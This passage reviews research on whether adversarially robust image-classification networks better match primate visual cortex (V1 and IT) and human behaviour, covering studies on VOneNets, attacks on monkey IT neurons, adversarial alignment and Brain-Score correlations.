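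The regression can make very different networks fit, so a high score does not show that the network works like the brain. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* reports this for nine networks with 8 to 201 layers. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes an earlier test by Kornblith and colleagues on copies of a network that started from different random weights. Linear regression failed to identify which layers of two copies corresponded, while a less flexible measure succeeded. That test did not use held-out data, which may explain part of the failure.

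The regression can also ignore features it does not need, so a network may have many features that the neurons lack and still score nearly as well. Predictivity does not directly measure robustness, because most test images contain no adversarial perturbations, and two models can respond similarly to every test image but very differently to small changes in those images.

### Robustness and the match with V1

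Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, found that convolutional networks with a layer more similar to V1 were more robust to attacks. Kong and colleagues found the same with different recordings and a partly different set of 40 networks, 14 of which had some form of robust training. Accuracy under attack correlated with V1 predictivity at R = 0.77.

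This correlation could arise merely because the 14 robust networks differ from the other 26 on both measures, as largely happened with Feather and colleagues' metamers. Comparisons within one architecture are therefore more convincing. The robust ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 both predicted V1 significantly better than their standard versions, and the improvement held for a wide range of training limits.

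Part of the reason may be that robust networks respond less to fine detail. Kong and colleagues showed the networks Gabor patches, which are small striped patterns, and recorded which stripe width each unit preferred. Many units in every network preferred the finest stripes, but relatively few V1 cells do. They then scored the similarity between each network's distribution of preferences and V1's. With robust training, the score rose from 0.763 to 0.817 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for the ResNet-18, though the second difference is smaller than the variation between repeated simulations. Across the 40 networks, the score correlated with robustness at 0.54 and with V1 predictivity at 0.66.

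Kong and colleagues also examined how the variance of the responses spreads over their principal components, the independent patterns of activity that together make up the responses. In V1, the variance of the nth component falls approximately as a power law:

variance of component n ∝ n^(−α)

Later components tend to represent finer details of the image. Components 101 to 1,000 contain 31% of the variance in the first 1,000 when the exponent α is 1, and 70% when it is 0.5. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, an exponent below 1 allows tiny changes in the image to cause unlimited changes in the responses.

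The exponent was close to 1 in both mouse and macaque V1, though Kong and colleagues caution that 166 neurons are too few to settle the macaque value. Robust networks generally had higher exponents than standard networks of the same architecture, but these were still far below 1. Across all 40 networks, the correlation between exponent and robustness was only 0.36 and did not hold up when the researchers used a different regression to choose the V1-like layer. The evidence for spatial frequency is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exponent.

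### A fixed model of V1 at the front of a network

Dapello, Marques and colleagues then tried to make networks more robust by making them resemble V1. Their VOneNets begin with a model of V1 and continue as ordinary convolutional networks, and training on ImageNet changes only the later stages. As Kong and colleagues describe it, the first stage reproduces known properties of V1, such as how many cells prefer each orientation and spatial frequency. VOneNets resisted small adversarial perturbations better than the networks they were based on, but adversarially trained networks did better against larger ones.

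Some of the improvement may come from random noise, which the V1 model includes because real neurons' responses vary from trial to trial. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) calls such noise surprisingly effective at reducing adversarial vulnerability, although it trades off against performance on unmodified inputs.

Noise can also cause gradient masking. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to exclude all seven VOneNets from a large comparison because the networks' altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated these networks' robustness. This is a reason to doubt the earlier results, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because attacking a network that contains random noise requires averaging the gradient over many draws, as Zhang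 and colleagues did for the multi-resolution ensemble.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) extended the approach by modeling the processing that occurs before V1. Its stated concern was common corruptions rather than adversarial attacks, so it does not resolve the doubt about VOneNets.

### How sensitive neurons in IT are

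Researchers had long assumed that biological neurons resist small perturbations much better than networks do. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this by attacking neurons in a monkey's IT. They defined the sensitivity of a recording site i as the average over images x of

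max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| / σᵢ

where rᵢ is the site's response and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its responses to unmodified images. A value of 1 means that the perturbation moves the response about as far as it normally varies between images. Dividing by σᵢ also makes spikes per second comparable with a network's activations.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a real neuron, so the researchers attacked a model of the neurons and improved it every day:

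1. Take an L2-robust ResNet-50 and add one output for each of 21 recording sites.
2. Use PGD to find perturbations that raise or lower each output as far as possible.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, and record the responses.
4. Retrain the model on these responses and use it to attack new images the next day.

On the sixth and last day of the experiment, perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 moved the responses 2.7 times as far as on the second day. The perturbations also had a much larger effect than random noise, which may explain why earlier experiments had missed this sensitivity.

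For a standard ResNet-50, perturbations moved the units of the penultimate layer by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive, in line with the usual assumption. But the units of two L2-robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The researchers could attack the networks directly but reached the neurons only through an imperfect model, so their figure for IT is a lower bound and the true gap is probably larger.

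Very small perturbations affected the neurons. An L2 length of 1 was enough, while changing one pixel from black to white has a length of √3, about 1.73. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell whether two images shown in quick succession were identical. They detected perturbations of length 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Larger perturbations could override an IT site's preference for particular objects. On average, with a perturbation of length about 4, an image from the least preferred category evoked as strong a response as images from the most preferred one. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unmodified images from the preferred category. Yet the altered images usually did not look like that category, unlike images altered to raise a robust classifier's score for a class.

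The same study provides some evidence that robustness improves the match with IT. Guo and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained with different limits on the size of the adversarial perturbations. They measured each network's overall similarity to IT, its neural predictivity and whether attacks on a layer also affected the neurons. The same layer of a network trained with an L2 limit of 2 did best on all three tests. But adversarial training has not reduced the mismatch with IT in every set of recordings, and the most accurate recent networks have tended to predict IT less well than older ones.

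### How behaviour could be more robust than neurons

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for the apparent stability of primate vision. Recognition may be less robust than people think, or the brain may correct errors by combining the responses of many neurons in IT or in areas that receive its signals. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments on human viewers lend some support to both explanations. People's answers changed, but the reported effects involved perturbations with a length of up to 30, far larger than those that overrode the preferences of IT sites. The two studies used different species and measures, and neither group could search directly for the smallest change that alters behaviour.

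Combining neurons can help because each of Guo and colleagues' attacks targeted a single site. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 sites. A perturbation that moves only one site by a standard deviation moves the average by a hundredth as much. To change the decision, an attacker needs a single perturbation that pushes many sites in the harmful direction. This protection is not guaranteed, since a standard ResNet-50 combines 2,048 features and is still easy to fool.

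Random variation in the responses may also protect against adversarial attacks. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* found that, in networks with noisy units, the representations of unmodified and adversarial inputs overlap. A readout that has learned to tolerate this noise may also tolerate a small adversarial shift.

The comparison also covers only 21 sites in one monkey, and each site can pick up signals from several neurons. It shows that robust training has made individual units about as stable as these sites, but it does not show that robust networks recognise objects as reliably as primates do.

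### Training a network to resemble IT

A correlation between brain similarity and robustness cannot show which causes the other. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the similarity directly. They recorded from IT in six macaques, then fine-tuned networks so that a late layer became more similar to the recordings while object recognition accuracy stayed high. Varying the training settings gave networks with a range of similarities to IT. They checked these similarities on animals whose recordings they had not used for training.

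Networks more similar to IT made errors more like people's on individual images and were more robust to attacks. Both improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training data. The networks had apparently learned something specific to the objects in that data rather than a general rule for robust vision.

This is stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of existing models, but it does not identify which property of the IT responses helps. As in the experiments with gradient targets, the extra training signal may have given the network useful information or only made it less sensitive to small changes. The second explanation is plausible because Guo and colleagues found that IT sites were much less sensitive to such changes than the units of a standard network.

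Two studies cited by Kong and colleagues also link robustness to V1-like representations. Li and colleagues made networks more robust by training them to represent images similarly to mouse V1. Safarani and colleagues trained a network to classify images and predict macaque V1 responses at the same time, which improved its robustness to common corruptions.

### Attack size and the features people use

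Robustness to larger perturbations does not guarantee that a network relies on the features people use. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, examined these two properties separately in 283 networks. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed each network's answer. They called the average L2 norm of these perturbations the network's "perturbation tolerance", and the correlation between the perturbations and human-made ClickMe maps its "adversarial alignment".

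More accurate networks tolerated larger perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and tolerance. But the perturbations that fooled them matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer with 89.6% accuracy, had an alignment of −0.15, while a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy had an alignment of 0.38.

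The tolerance figures are less reliable than standard measures of robust accuracy because each attack used only three PGD steps. A short attack can miss smaller perturbations that would fool the network, especially when the network's gradients are hard to follow. Image size may also affect the figures. The most accurate network takes images 336 pixels wide, and at that width the same change per pixel has 1.5 times the L2 length it has at 224 pixels.

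Adversarially trained networks partly escaped the trade-off by combining high tolerance with moderate alignment, but they were less accurate. Even so, attacks on them altered the background at least as much as the object. A gradient can therefore look meaningful to people without focusing on the parts they consider important.

Linsley and colleagues also tested networks trained with the neural harmonizer, which adds a loss that penalizes differences between a network's saliency maps and the ClickMe maps at several scales. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, and was 14% more accurate. Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. This result is partly circular because the harmonized networks were trained on the same kind of maps, although the test used different images. The gain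 in tolerance is more informative, since the harmonizer does not train for it directly.

### Which brain and behaviour tests go with robustness

Hoak and colleagues looked for a general link between robust accuracy and scores on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection for comparing vision models with primate brains and behaviour. They studied 144 models and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at three L-infinity limits. The table shows how much of the variance in robust accuracy each average score explained.

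| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on recognition tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships was statistically significant at the largest limit, which is still well below the 4/255 commonly used on ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose small limits so that robust accuracy would vary across the models instead of falling to zero for most of them.

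By comparison, a correlation of 0.77 explains about 60% of the variance. The results are compatible because Kong and colleagues studied only V1, and about a third of their networks were trained to be robust. Averaging many tests can hide a link that exists for only a few of them.

Some individual tests did correlate more clearly with robust accuracy:

- At the two smaller limits, the strongest neural correlations were with predictivity for V4 and IT. At the largest, the strongest was with predictivity for V2 responses to natural-looking textures.
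- Among the behavioural tests, the clearest links at the smallest limit were with tests of how well people and networks recognise objects from silhouettes or after someone has distorted their shape. Robust models tended to depend on intact shapes, as people do.
- Among the recognition tasks, the link that persisted at larger limits was with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Robust models more often chose the shape.

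Tests based on fMRI, which measures blood flow rather than the activity of individual neurons, tended to have the most negative correlations. Many behavioural correlations also turned negative at the larger limits.

These patterns need confirmation. The 105 tests and three limits give 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if the correlations were independent and no real link existed. The scale on the researchers' chart runs from −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests that even the "strong" correlations are moderate. The results also changed with the set of models. In an earlier version with 118 models, Hoak and colleagues found that average neural similarity explained up to 13% of the variance and was significant at all three limits. That version also listed V1 responses to textures among the strongest tests, in agreement with Kong and colleagues.

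Newer recordings suggest that Brain-Score and similar benchmarks may overstate how well a network models vision during a task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* points out that these benchmarks rely on animals or people passively viewing images. The study recorded from 155 and 109 reliable IT sites in two macaques, both during passive viewing and while the animals had to tell objects apart. As the title indicates, networks matched IT less well when the task placed greater demands on the animals.

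Other recent work tries to make the comparison stricter. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) bases the mapping from a network to a brain on the mappings that work between animals. Its mappings predicted neural activity accurately and still distinguished between brain areas, so a mapping does not need unlimited flexibility to fit well. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying the similarity of neural representations using decision variable correlation*, compare decisions decoded from a network with those decoded from macaque visual cortex, trial by trial. This tests whether the shared part of the responses matters for recognising objects, which a regression on all the responses cannot show.
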